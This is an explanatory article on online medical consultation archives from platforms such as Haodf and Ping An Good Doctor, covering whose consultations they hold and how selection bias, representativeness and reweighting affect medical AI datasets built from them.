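# Online medical consultations as AI data: which patients they represent and how the datasets should be documented

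## Online consultations and the datasets made from them

In an online medical consultation, someone asks a doctor a health question over the internet and the doctor replies, usually in writing and without examining the patient. The University Hospital of Zurich offered the first such service to the public in 1999, according to *Provision of Paid Web-Based Medical Consultation in China* (Li, Yan and Song, 2019). China now has some very large services. *Enterprise-led internet healthcare provision in China* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) counts some 40 million consultations by about 150,000 doctors on Haodf, also known as Good Doctor Online, between 2008 and 2022. *Characteristics of Online Health Care Services From China's Largest Online Medical Platform* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) reports that Ping An Good Doctor, a separate company whose own researchers wrote the paper, had handled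 more than 820 million since 2014.

Online consultation services produce written records, which developers of medical AI collect. A consultation dataset is a collection of written exchanges in which people ask doctors or an AI system health questions online. These people came to the service themselves rather than being sampled from a population of patients. The conclusions the data can support depend a good deal on how they came to use the service.

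### From form to archive

According to *Diabetes self-management in online health communities*, text is the most popular way to consult a doctor on Haodf. A text consultation starts with a form that has fields for the illness, its duration, medications, allergies, past diseases and the help the person wants. The person then chats with the doctor, who can choose to add a diagnosis and some advice at the end.

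*MedDialog* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a dataset built partly from Haodf, reproduces one such record. Someone has filled in the form about a baby with red, itchy eyes and mentions in the chat that the baby has drunk little milk since birth. The doctor suspects an inflamed eyelid and recommends an ointment twice a day. All messages from the family's side are labelled "Patient", although the patient is the baby and someone else wrote them.

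A statement about the "users" of a platform may refer to either askers or patients. The asker is the person who types the question, and the patient is the person whose health it concerns. In a proxy question, somebody asks on behalf of someone else, such as a baby or an elderly parent, so the asker and the patient can be decades apart in age.

Haodf then anonymizes the record of the exchange and shows it to every visitor by default, so that people with similar complaints can learn from it (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2020, *Privacy Protection in Online Health Communities*). If the doctor sets a consultation to private, visitors see only its topic.

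Public archives of online consultations give developers data that is otherwise scarce. Privacy rules make conversations between doctors and patients very hard to obtain, and the earlier dialogue datasets that He and colleagues list held roughly 500 to 1,100 conversations each, on five diseases at most. An archive offers hundreds of thousands of questions in ordinary people's words, each with a doctor's reply. Developers can use these pairs to train a model to write such replies, or to test one, without knowing who asked the questions. *Quality and Dependability of ChatGPT and DingXiangYuan Forums for Remote Orthopedic Consultations*, for example, used questions from a Chinese paid-consultation site, Doctor DingXiang, to compare ChatGPT with the doctors there.

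### One fever, followed to the end

Suppose a mother notices late one evening that her three-week-old baby feels hot. Several things have to happen before her question reaches a dataset, and some cases drop out at each step. The process that determines which people or cases enter the data is called selection.

When a baby has a fever and is or seems ill, the mother has to decide that the fever needs a professional before she seeks a consultation. Another mother might wait until morning or call her own mother, and that fever would not be recorded anywhere. People also use these services without being ill. On Ping An Good Doctor, some ask which tea protects the eyesight, and Jiang and colleagues found that questions about no particular disease were more common than any single diagnosis.

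Doctors treat fever in a very young baby as urgent, so many parents will go straight to a hospital, and the most alarming fevers probably never reach an online consultation. In studies that Wang and colleagues review, younger patients, people in remote regions and better-educated mothers were more willing to accept a remote consultation. Rural residents of Guangdong province held back because they lacked knowledge, trust and material support. Living far from a hospital can therefore give a family a reason to consult online while its circumstances keep it from doing so. Use also varies by time of day, with 9 PM one of three daily peaks on Ping An Good Doctor.

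People who consult doctors online must also choose a platform, and platforms differ in their rules and prices. iCliniq, an English-language service, lets new users post their first query free and advertises access to a doctor at any hour for a "midnight fever". HealthTap's free service discourages questions that seek a diagnosis or treatment, according to *How do I ask an anonymous question?* It also asks users to write in standard English, and asks that a parent or guardian submit questions for anyone under 16, which partly explains the site's proxy questions about children. On Haodf, doctors set their own fees, with a median of 49 yuan.

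An online consultation also depends on a doctor replying. HealthTap tells users to expect a reply within about a day, which is too slow for patients who need an answer sooner. On Haodf, doctors answer in their spare time. Li and colleagues found that 85% of them worked in top-tier hospitals, compared with 47% of China's doctors overall. A third of the doctors on Haodf had received no online patients in half a year, so the archive also over-represents a minority of popular doctors.

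Even after a doctor answers a patient's question, the exchange may not become public, because the doctor can hide it. Patients with stigmatised conditions such as HIV have the most reason to want this, so a larger share of consultations may be hidden for some diseases than for others. Doctor DingXiang displays only about 100 consultations for each disease, however many took place. *Web-Based Asynchronous Teleconsulting for Consumers in Colombia* describes Doctor Chat, a service that publishes questions automatically but leaves the demographic fields optional. A question about a baby could therefore appear without the baby's age, the fact that matters most to a doctor reading it.

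A researcher's program then has to find the page while the site displays it. The program ran for ten days in May 2023 for the orthopaedic study and for a month that autumn for Wang and colleagues. Finally, the researcher has to keep the record. The orthopaedic team kept 82 of 800 cases, partly because it discarded spoken answers. Jiang and colleagues started with 113.8 million records from one year and analysed diseases in 35.3 million. They dropped chats that had never started, consultations in traditional Chinese medicine, temporary channels such as one for COVID-19, and records with a label that the system attached automatically when, for example, a user stopped replying. Each exclusion makes sense for their purpose, but the last could remove some of the most serious cases, such as a mother who stopped replying because she was driving her sick baby to the hospital.

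Modest differences at each step multiply. If two groups are the same size, but members of one are 1.5 times as likely as members of the other to get through each of four steps, the favoured group ends up about five times as numerous in the data (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), though no single step looks badly skewed. The same arithmetic applies to any subgroup, meaning patients who share a feature such as age band, sex, region or condition. The finished dataset holds only the cases that got through every step, so nobody can tell from it alone how many were lost or at which steps.

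### What people mean by "representative"

Dataset builders sometimes try to allay this worry. He et al., for example, write that the diversity of their patients "greatly minimizes population biases". This claim could mean several things, and whether it is right depends on which one they meant.

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted those ideas out in a series of papers in 1979 and 1980, after finding that authors used "representative sample" in at least six ways. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, carry the six over to AI:

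- Bare assertion. The author calls the data representative and gives no reason.
- Absence of selective forces. Nothing favoured one member of the population over another, as in a fair lottery. The chain from fever to dataset is close to the opposite.
- A miniature. Each group has the same share in the sample as in the population.
- The typical case. One example stands for its kind, as the mother's message might stand for night-time fever questions in general.
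- Coverage. Every relevant part of the population appears at least once, in whatever proportion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare this to Noah's Ark.
- A stand-in for a particular sampling method, which the author specifies later on.

*MedDialog* reassures readers about its patient population by reporting that its Chinese patients come from 31 provincial-level regions and many ages and occupations. This breadth is useful, but it does not show what share of patients comes from each group. A dataset can include every province and every age while most of its patients come from a few provinces and age groups.

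Covering every kind of patient can conflict with matching the population's proportions. In a country with ten births a year per thousand people, babies under a month old make up less than 0.1% of the population. A sample of 10,000 people that matched those proportions would contain about eight such babies, most without a fever. Testing a model on feverish newborns therefore requires far more of them than their share of the population. Even random selection doesn't guarantee that a sample will match the population. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, gives the example of a large American psychiatric survey that used careful random selection but ended up with 47.5% men, compared with 49.1% in the population.

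Choosing data to be typical can leave people out. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, give the example of *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life, yet they left the answers of its Black residents out of their results. Their ideal of the typical American town shaped the data. Chasalow and Levy also explain that only the whole population matches itself on every variable and every combination of variables. Anyone choosing a sample therefore has to decide which variables matter, and they need a purpose to do so.

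The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) does not think a formal definition of a representative sample exists. He considers a sample representative if it can usefully represent the population, which depends on what the sample is used for. Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, illustrate this with a treatment whose effect depends on two other characteristics, both rarely pronounced in the population. A sample that mirrors the population gives the right overall effect, but it contains too few people in whom these characteristics are pronounced to show how the effect varies. Spreading the sample evenly across both characteristics shows this variation but gives the wrong overall effect.

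Some statisticians would rather stop using the word "representative". One of them objected in a comment on Gelman's post that it works like a seal of approval, even though nobody can confirm that a sample is free of selection bias by inspecting it. Chasalow and Levy don't go that far, but conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone". Their position seems more practical, since people who build and use datasets will keep comparing samples with populations, whatever they call it. Representativeness here means how well a dataset stands in for a named target population, for a named purpose. The target population is the people about whom a researcher draws a conclusion, or whom a developer wants a model to serve.

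The survey statistician Leslie Kish required the definition of a population to specify four things, which *Sampling and weighting of the Austrian Psychiatric Prevalence Survey (APPS)* lists as content, units, extent and time. "Children with fever" is therefore incomplete, and a full definition would be "babies under 28 days old with a fever, counted by baby and not by question, in Shandong province, in 2026".

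### Three populations for one archive

Take a public archive like Haodf's, and three groups it might have to stand in for.

A health authority might want to know how many newborns among all its residents run a fever in a year, or how common eczema is. The archive is a poor guide to either. Respiratory infection or fever was the topic of 16% of Haodf consultations, but that total excludes residents who stayed well or didn't consult online. The median patient was 29, and more records from the same source would not bring in the missing people. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability in an Era of Digital and Big Data*, sees this as a general problem with digital traces: researchers often cannot say which population produced them, let alone how it relates to the one they want to study.

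A hospital cares about the people who attend its clinics, and they don't represent all local residents either. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* gives the example of gum-disease patients at a specialist clinic, who do not represent all adults. If the hospital wants a model that sorts arrivals by urgency, the archive's overlap with its patients may be good enough for mild rashes. But Jiang and colleagues found that moderate problems were far more common than severe ones in online consultations. The newborns with the worst fevers went to the hospital, so the archive is most likely to lack the severe cases, on which the model must not fail.

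The same archive looks much better suited to a company building a health chatbot, because the chatbot's future users will also type from home, in their own words, with nobody to examine the patient, and often about somebody else. The mother's exchange is close to ideal for teaching the chatbot to understand a frightened parent and to ask how old the baby is. The match is still imperfect, because people may tell a machine things they would not tell a doctor, and a chatbot that charges nothing per question will draw people whom a fee of 49 yuan kept away. Nobody can compare the two groups directly until the chatbot has users. Even if the groups matched perfectly, the company would need to know what happened to the baby after the chat ended to judge whether the chatbot's advice is safe.

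## What can be inferred from people who selected themselves

An estimate about a population from an archive of consultations is biased to the extent that consulting a doctor online is correlated with whatever the researcher wants to measure. In an invented town of 1,000 residents, 100 have eczema. Over one year, 30% of the residents with eczema and 10% of the others ask a doctor a question online. The archive then covers 30 people with eczema and 90 without, so a researcher using it would estimate the town's eczema rate at 25%, when the true rate is 10%.

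A short formula gives this error exactly. Let G be the quantity of interest, here 1 for a resident with eczema and 0 for anyone else. Let R be 1 for a resident who is in the data and 0 for one who is not. Then:

mean in the data − mean in the population = Cov(R, G) / E(R)

The bias is the covariance between being included and the quantity measured, divided by the inclusion rate. In the town, 3% of residents both have eczema and appear in the archive. If eczema were unrelated to consulting, that share would be 12% × 10% = 1.2%. The covariance is the difference, 0.018, and dividing it by the inclusion rate of 0.12 gives a bias of 0.15.

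More data from the same service would not remove the bias. If every resident became twice as likely to use it, 60% of those with eczema and 20% of the others would consult. The archive would grow to 240 people, and a quarter of them would still have eczema. The bias also depends on what is being estimated. Blood group probably has little to do with whether someone consults a doctor online, so an archive that recorded it could give a decent estimate of how common type O is, even if its estimate for eczema were far off.

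### Quality, quantity and difficulty

The Harvard statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split the same error into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between being in the data and the quantity measured. Meng calls it the data defect correlation, and it measures data quality. The second depends only on f, the share of the population that the data cover, and falls to zero when they cover everyone. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. It reflects how hard the quantity is to estimate, since one person would be enough if everyone had the same value. For eczema in the town, the three factors are about 0.185, 2.71 and 0.3, and their product is again 0.15.

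The identity follows from algebra and holds however people came to be in the data, provided the recorded values are correct. But researchers cannot calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. They need an outside benchmark, such as an election result, or a plausible value from a similar study.

Random sampling keeps ρ very small, at around 1/√N for a population of size N. This is why a random poll of 1,000 people works about as well for a country as for a city. When people select themselves, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows. The error is then √(N − 1) × ρ times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. For a fixed sample size, a given correlation therefore causes a larger error in a larger population.

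Meng's election example shows how much a small correlation can distort an estimate. Suppose that polls before the 2016 US presidential election had together collected answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, and that half of all eligible voters supported Donald Trump. If 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else, the correlation between answering and supporting Trump (ρ) would be about −0.005, and the polls would put his support at 47.5%. That estimate would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400 people. Meng found a correlation of roughly this size in a large survey from that election.

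The number 400 is an effective sample size, the size of a random sample with the same average squared error. It is approximately f / (1 − f) divided by ρ². Even if Haodf's 40 million consultations came from 40 million different people, or 2.9% of China's population, the election's correlation would make them only as accurate as a random sample of about 1,200 people for estimating a population average. With a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size would be about 12. Being ill is probably a much stronger reason to consult a doctor than supporting a candidate is to ignore a pollster, so 12 may be closer for many diseases.

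A large dataset can still give a better estimate than a small survey when its coverage is very high. Meng compares a survey that samples 1% of a population and gets answers from 60% of them with an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population. The survey gives the better estimate only if the correlation between being included and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as large in the administrative dataset as in the survey. At 50% coverage, the threshold falls to 13. For an archive that covers a few percent of a population, it is much lower still.

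### Vaccine surveys with a known answer

Researchers can seldom check a self-selected dataset against the truth, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose. A survey that recruited through Facebook got about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse got about 75,000 per wave, and the Axios-Ipsos survey got about 1,000.

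In May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. The small survey was off by 4.2 points in mid-May, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were centred on the wrong number and too narrow to see on a graph. In April, its quarter of a million weekly responses gave an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

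Meng describes this as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The blog discussion *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) attributes the apparent paradox to error bars that include only sampling error when they should include total error.

The Facebook survey's weights took no account of education, which explains part of its error. Even after weighting, people without a college degree were under-represented by nearly 20 points, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine. But Household Pulse weighted on education and race and was still off by 14 points. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the small survey using only the age and gender variables that Facebook's survey used, it overestimated uptake by 2 points, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting here. Ipsos drew the small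 survey's panel from postal addresses and supplied tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

A small or carefully designed survey can also go wrong. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 German surveys and found that 29 differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, with a median error of 9.8 points across all 34. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that in India, the Facebook survey had an average error of 37 points, while a telephone survey based on random sampling was still 14 points off. The effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the telephone survey.

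All these surveys invited people who had no pressing reason to answer. People who consult a doctor online usually have a health worry, which is often what a researcher wants to count. Consultation archives are therefore likely to be a worse guide than the surveys to how common a disease is.

### Reweighting Haodf to the census

Analysts usually correct for self-selection by reweighting, which survey statisticians call poststratification. They give under-represented groups more weight so that each group's share matches its share of the target population. Wang and colleagues published counts for Haodf by age and topic, which are enough to try this.

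The target in this example is China's population in the 2020 census. China's National Bureau of Statistics (2021), in *Communiqué of the Seventh National Population Census (No. 5)*, reports that 18.7% of the population was 60 or over. The communiqué divides people under 60 only at age 15, so the other three census shares below are sums of the census's five-year age groups. Each weight is the census share divided by the Haodf share.

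| Age band | Haodf consultations | Census population | Weight | Lung cancer, share of the band's consultations | Prenatal check-ups, share of the band's consultations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 25.3% | 23.1% | 0.91 | 0.03% | 0.20% |
| 20–39 | 45.6% | 27.7% | 0.61 | 0.11% | 4.37% |
| 40–59 | 19.9% | 30.5% | 1.53 | 1.91% | 0.27% |
| 60 and over | 9.2% | 18.7% | 2.03 | 4.90% | 0.01% |
| All, as recorded | | | | 0.89% | 2.10% |
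| All, reweighted | | | | 1.54% | 1.34% |

The reweighted share for lung cancer is the sum of its share in each age band multiplied by that band's share of the census population: 0.231 × 0.03 + 0.277 × 0.11 + 0.305 × 1.91 + 0.187 × 4.90 ≈ 1.54%. Lung cancer's share rises by almost three-quarters because it is mostly a topic for older patients, whom the archive under-represents. The share for prenatal check-ups falls by about a third for the opposite reason. These results depend little on the exact census shares, since moving two percentage points of the population between neighbouring bands would change either figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

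The result depends more on which characteristics the analyst chooses to match. Women account for about two-thirds of Haodf consultations in the 20–39 age band. If the weights also made each age band half female, the weighted share of prenatal check-ups would fall further, to about 1.0%, while that of lung cancer would barely change, at 1.56%. The archive doesn't show when an analyst has adjusted for enough characteristics.

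Uneven weights have a cost, because the estimate then leans on fewer records. Kish's formula for the effective sample size measures that cost:

effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²)

CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For the four age weights, CV² is about 0.23, so the 40.5 million consultations have an effective sample size of about 33 million. The 95% margin of error on the reweighted lung cancer share is roughly 0.004 percentage points. Patients who consult repeatedly make the margin wider, but even ten consultations per patient would widen it only about threefold.

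Before reweighting, the estimate had a margin of error of about 0.003 points. Correcting for age alone moved the estimate by 0.65 points, more than 200 times that margin. The margin accounted only for random error, so quoting it with the original share would have given a precise but wrong estimate.

Kish's figure is easy to confuse with the effective sample size in Meng's calculation, but it covers only the extra random error from uneven weights, whereas Meng's also includes bias. The Facebook vaccine survey had around 170,000 effective responses a week by Kish's measure, but fewer than 10 when bias was included.

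### Why 1.54% is not a prevalence

The corrected figure is the share of Haodf consultations that would concern lung cancer if the consultations had the census's age structure and each age band kept asking about the same things. It differs from prevalence, which is the share of people who have a disease, because one patient in treatment may account for ten consultations and healthy people who never write are not counted. In the table, lung cancer was the topic of 4.9% of consultations for patients aged 60 and over, which does not mean that about one in twenty older people in China has it.

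The share of prenatal check-ups can be roughly compared with the share of people who are pregnant, which is about 0.75% at any time in a country with ten births a year per thousand people. Reweighting brings the share of check-ups closer to this figure, from 2.10% to 1.34%. It is still higher, but there is no reason to expect the two shares to match.

The same arithmetic can give a figure much closer to a prevalence when the data come from examinations. *Trends in the Prevalence of Common Retinal and Optic Nerve Diseases* used the 2020 census to adjust records of 1.9 million people who attended annual physical examinations in China. Its denominator includes people with healthy eyes, as a prevalence requires. But people who attend check-ups may still differ from people of the same age and sex who don't.

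The census is also the wrong target for some purposes. If a company's chatbot will mostly serve young parents, matching its test data to the national population would make the data less representative of its users.

### When reweighting fails

If an archive contains no patients over 90, weighting cannot add them. The 60-and-over band hides this gap, since an analyst who doubles its weight may be counting 65-year-olds twice in place of 90-year-olds. Narrower bands would expose the gap but leave some groups with a handful of records and very large weights. Meng warns that estimates of this kind are very sensitive to errors in the weights, because one small estimated inclusion rate can let a single record dominate the estimate.

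Reweighting also assumes that, within a group, the people who ask resemble the people who do not. Weighting by age, for example, assumes that a 65-year-old with lung cancer is no more likely to consult than a healthy 65-year-old, which is plainly false. Household Pulse failed less obviously, because its weights gave people without degrees their proper share, but those who answered may have been more willing to take the vaccine than those who didn't. In the weighted version of Meng's identity, the correlation is the part that remains after weighting, so weights reduce the error only if they lower this correlation enough to offset the unevenness they add.

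The third failure comes from incorrect labels. In a proxy question, the recorded age may be the asker's. If a 35-year-old woman asks about her 70-year-old father's lung cancer and the record carries her age, the case falls in the 20–39 band and gets a weight of 0.61 instead of 2.03. Reweighting then reduces the record's influence when it should increase it. Some of the 21,217 lung cancer consultations that Wang and colleagues list for patients aged 20–39 could be of this kind, but we can't tell from the totals.

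Similarly, in India, men made up 84% of the Facebook survey's respondents and still 66% after weighting, compared with 52% of the adult population. Yang and colleagues suggest that the weights relied on Facebook profiles that did not match the respondents, since people in India often share accounts and misstate their gender online.

### A different mix or a different link

Most developers of medical AI want a model to learn a relationship, such as how likely a diagnosis is given the patient's symptoms and age, rather than to estimate prevalence. A model can still learn such a relationship correctly from a dataset with a very skewed mix of patients.

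Suppose that lung cancer is present in 1% of 30-year-olds who cough up blood and 10% of 70-year-olds who do (again, the numbers are invented). In an archive where 90% of such questions concern 30-year-olds and the rest concern 70-year-olds, 1.9% of the patients have cancer. In a clinic where half of these patients are 30 and half are 70, the figure is 5.5%. A model given each patient's age can still learn the 1% and the 10% from either place, and the mix affects only how precisely it learns them. Among 10,000 such questions in the archive, 1,000 concern 70-year-olds, enough to estimate their risk to within about 2 percentage points. Among 100 questions, only ten would concern 70-year-olds, far too few for a useful estimate.

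If the archive omits age, the model can learn only the pooled figure of 1.9%, and it will badly underestimate older patients' risk. A skewed patient mix does little harm if the model receives the skewed characteristic as input and each group has enough cases, but without that input the model learns a wrong link between symptom and diagnosis.

The link can also change because the diagnosis itself affects who consults. Consider 1,000 newborns with a fever, of whom 100 have a serious infection. Many parents of the sickest babies go straight to the hospital, so suppose that 20% of the seriously ill babies and 60% of the others reach an online doctor. The archive then holds 20 seriously ill babies among 560, or 3.6%, when the true share is 10%. Age weights change nothing, because all the babies are newborns. The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

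odds of the disease in the data = odds in the population × (inclusion rate of the ill / inclusion rate of the others)

Here the odds of illness fall from 1:9 to 1:27 in the dataset, because ill babies are a third as likely to be included as well babies. The relationship between the information given to the model and illness stays the same only if ill and well patients with the same information are equally likely to be included.

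How much trouble this selection causes depends on what the parents write. If they go to the hospital because the baby is drowsy and refuses milk, and the online messages mention these signs whenever they are present, the model can compare babies with the same signs. Those babies may be equally likely to appear in the archive, in which case the link is sound. The link is unreliable if parents go because the baby looks wrong in a way they would never have described in a message, or because a nurse next door told them to. And if every drowsy baby goes to the hospital, the archive has no examples from which a model could learn what drowsiness means.

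Comparisons between patients are sometimes safer than absolute risks. If selection cuts the odds of serious infection to a third for every combination of symptoms, a model trained on the archive will understate every baby's risk but still rank the babies correctly. Yang and colleagues found a related pattern in the vaccine surveys, where estimates of changes over time and of differences between women and men had larger effective sample sizes than estimates of the overall vaccination rate. Comparisons are safer only if the bias is similar on both sides, which is not guaranteed. Bradley and colleagues found that the two big American surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, because their errors grew from month to month.

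The link between symptoms and a diagnosis can change over time even if the same kinds of people consult. On Haodf, pneumonia became the second most common topic in 2020, when COVID-19 arrived. A patient with a cough and fever was more likely to have pneumonia that year than the year before, and a model trained on records from 2008 to 2022 would learn a probability somewhere between the two.

Whether a changed link matters depends on the target population. If the chatbot's future users choose between it and the hospital as these parents did, 3.6% is the right risk for a feverish newborn whose parents ask the chatbot. If all the other babies went to the hospital, 80 of the 440 there would be seriously ill, or 18%, and a triage model trained on the archive would dangerously underestimate their risk. Reweighting the archive by age, sex or region cannot recover the 18%. A hospital could estimate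 the risk to within about 4 percentage points by following up 300 consecutive newborns who arrive with a fever.

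## Who appears in the records of consultation platforms

To choose sensible weights for an archive, or judge whether it suits a chatbot or a clinic, developers need to know whose consultations it holds. For the Chinese platforms, most of the evidence comes from the studies of Haodf and Ping An Good Doctor. Wang and colleagues, most of them academics at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, could use only what Haodf displays. Jiang and colleagues used Ping An's own database, so they could also count users and see where they lived. Their employer had an interest in a favourable account, however, so their counts are probably more reliable than their explanations.

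### Young adults and small children

Half of Haodf's consultations concern patients aged 19 to 43. The age distribution peaks among people aged 20 to 39 and again among children under 5. These children account for 13.6% of consultations, about two and a half times their share of China's population in the 2020 census (about 5.5%). People aged 60 or over appear about half as often as their share of the population would suggest. Ping An's users are similar in age, with a mean of 27.3, and people aged 19 to 35 are the largest group in most of its departments.

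Women and girls account for about 57% of consultations on Haodf and 60% on Ping An Good Doctor. The counts that Wang and colleagues published by age and sex show that this majority comes entirely from the middle of the age range:

| Age band on Haodf | Female share | Most common topics, female patients | Most common topics, male patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 44% | Respiratory infection or fever 18%, skin 12%, gynaecology 6% | Respiratory infection or fever 18%, skin 9%, urology 6% |
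| 20–39 | 66% | Gynaecology 28%, respiratory infection or fever 15%, skin 10% | Respiratory infection or fever 20%, urology 13%, skin 10% |
| 40–59 | 58% | Gynaecology 21%, respiratory infection or fever 16%, bones and joints 9% | Respiratory infection or fever 16%, bones and joints 10%, liver 6% |
| 60 and over | 48% | Respiratory infection or fever 13%, bones and joints 13%, heart 7% | Respiratory infection or fever 11%, heart 8%, bones and joints 8% |

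Men slightly outnumber women among the oldest patients, although China has more women than men over 60. Reducing the share of women across the whole archive to correct for their overrepresentation would therefore make its oldest patients less representative of the population.

Gynaecological questions about women aged 20 to 39 outnumber questions about heart problems in men over 60 by 22 to 1. The archive still contains 154,066 of these heart questions, enough for many training purposes, but a random sample of 10,000 consultations would include only about 38 of them.

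### Different platforms, different patients

The two platforms' patients look similar in age and sex, but much less so in region. Among Ping An records that give a province, 18.4% came from Shandong, 15.6% from Yunnan, 7.2% from Shaanxi and 5.5% from Guangdong. Yunnan had only 3.3% of China's population in 2020. Its capital, Kunming, had more visits than any other city, and more than five times as many per resident as Shanghai.

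Jiang and colleagues attribute the lead of these four provinces to large populations, a shortage of top-tier hospitals, good internet access and, above all, open attitudes to technology. Population size can't explain Yunnan's share, and open attitudes seem a weak explanation for Guangdong, which had 8.9% of the population and therefore used the service less than average. The researchers also didn't measure attitudes, and a marketing campaign or a deal with a local insurer could produce the same geographic pattern.

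Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Shandong and Jiangsu rank highest on Haodf, but these are the locations of the doctors' hospitals, because Wang and colleagues could not see where the patients lived. A patient in a Yunnan village who consults a Beijing specialist counts towards Beijing. A dataset description that gave these figures as the patients' regions would be wrong, and using them to weight the data would add to the error.

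The two platforms also differ in what patients consult about. On Ping An Good Doctor, gynaecology and obstetrics account for 19.2% of consultations, dermatology for 17.0% and paediatrics for 14.4%, so three of the 76 departments handle just over half of all consultations. Paediatrics and obstetrics also lead on Haodf, but dermatology is not among its five busiest departments, and skin diseases make up 8.7% of its consultations. Traditional Chinese medicine ranks third on Haodf, but Jiang and colleagues removed it from the Ping An data before counting.

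Haodf seems to attract more people who want a specialist than Ping An does. Doctors with senior titles gave 76% of Haodf's consultations, and 360,064 of its consultations were about lung cancer. Ping An relied on about 1,800 in-house medical staff, backed by some 10,000 outside experts, and many of its users had general questions. The training data for a model trained only on Ping An's records would probably include more rashes and fewer follow-up questions about cancer treatment than the data for one trained on Haodf's.

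Percentages from the same platform may describe different sets of records. Ping An's provincial shares come from the full year of records, 91.2% of which include a province, while its department figures come from the roughly one-third of records left after exclusions. In the full set, 97.1% of records include an age but only 71.7% include a diagnosis, so a table of diseases leaves out many people whom a table of ages includes.

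The mix of consultations in a dataset also depends on when it was collected. Ping An's daily visits rose by 23% during China's first COVID-19 outbreak and afterwards reached 53% above their pre-outbreak level. General internal medicine grew from 11.7% of consultations to 16.0% during the outbreak, then fell to 14.4%. A dataset collected from the app in February 2020 would therefore differ from one collected six months earlier.

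### Users compared with everyone registered

A platform can have mostly young users without over-representing young people. In *Implementation of Integrated Telemedicine Services in Resource‐Limited Somalia*, Dirie, Ahmed and Mohamed (2026) found that 63% of a Somali platform's 610 users were 30 or younger, and took this as a sign of strong engagement among young people. They also report that about 75% of Somalia's population is under 30, so young people were, if anything, under-represented on the platform.

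England offers a much better denominator, because nearly all residents are registered with a general practice. Patients can ask their practice for help through an online form, and staff then reply in writing, telephone or arrange an appointment. Fonseca, MacKenna and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Online Consultation Systems or Remote Consulting in England*, searched the records of 20.7 million people whose practices used the same record software in 2019 and 2020. They looked for codes that staff enter for online consultations and similar digital contacts, and found at least one for 1.09 million patients, or 5.3%. Dividing their counts by the number of registered patients gives the rate for each group:

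| Group | Registered patients | Share of online users | Share of the group with an online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 1–18 | 4.3 million | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| 18–40 | 5.7 million | 32.3% | 6.1% |
| 40–50 | 2.8 million | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| 50–60 | 2.9 million | 16.5% | 6.1% |
| 60–70 | 2.3 million | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| 70–80 | 1.7 million | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| Over 80 | 0.7 million | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Women and girls | 10.3 million | 60.8% | 6.4% |
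| Men and boys | 10.4 million | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| Most deprived fifth of areas | 4.2 million | 15.7% | 4.0% |
| Least deprived fifth of areas | 3.8 million | 20.5% | 5.8% |

People aged 18 to 40 are the largest group of users, mainly because that band is so wide. Use hardly varies with age between 18 and 60 and falls only moderately after that. People aged 18 to 40 were about 1.2 times as likely to have an online code as people over 60. On Haodf, the corresponding ratio of consultations per person is more than 3 using the 2020 census, and about 2 using the younger population of 2010. The comparison is rough because one figure counts patients and the other counts consultations, but older people are clearly not always as scarce in online medicine as they are on Haodf.

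The English data also show no peak among small children, though the age groups used could obscure one. Fonseca and colleagues left out babies under 1, so parents' consultations about them are missing, and put everyone else up to 18 in a single band.

The age pattern looks steeper when the comparison group is people who were in touch with their practice. After adjusting for sex and past illnesses, Fonseca and colleagues found that these patients' odds of an online consultation were 1.94 times as high at ages 18 to 40 as at 60 to 70, and 0.53 times as high at 80 and over. Older people contact their doctors more often, mostly by other routes. Registered patients are the better comparison group for a chatbot that anyone might use, while everyone who contacts the practice is the better group for sorting incoming requests.

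Women are overrepresented among users of online consultations partly because they are already overrepresented in ordinary consultations. In a Scottish trial of the eConsult system, *Evaluation of a Digital Consultation and Self-Care Advice Tool in Primary Care*, women were 50.4% of registered patients, 60% of those in ordinary consultations and 67% of online users. In England the figures were 49.7%, 53.4% and 60.8%. In both countries, the odds that a patient was a woman were about 35% higher in online consultations than in ordinary ones.

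Online users in England also had fewer long-term illnesses than other patients in touch with their practice. A history of high blood pressure was recorded for 16.0% of online users and 22.6% of the others. This gap almost disappeared when Fonseca and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses, but diabetes remained less common among online users. Asthma and depression were more common among them both before and after adjustment. Weighting by age and sex might therefore correct the share of patients with high blood pressure but not the share with diabetes.

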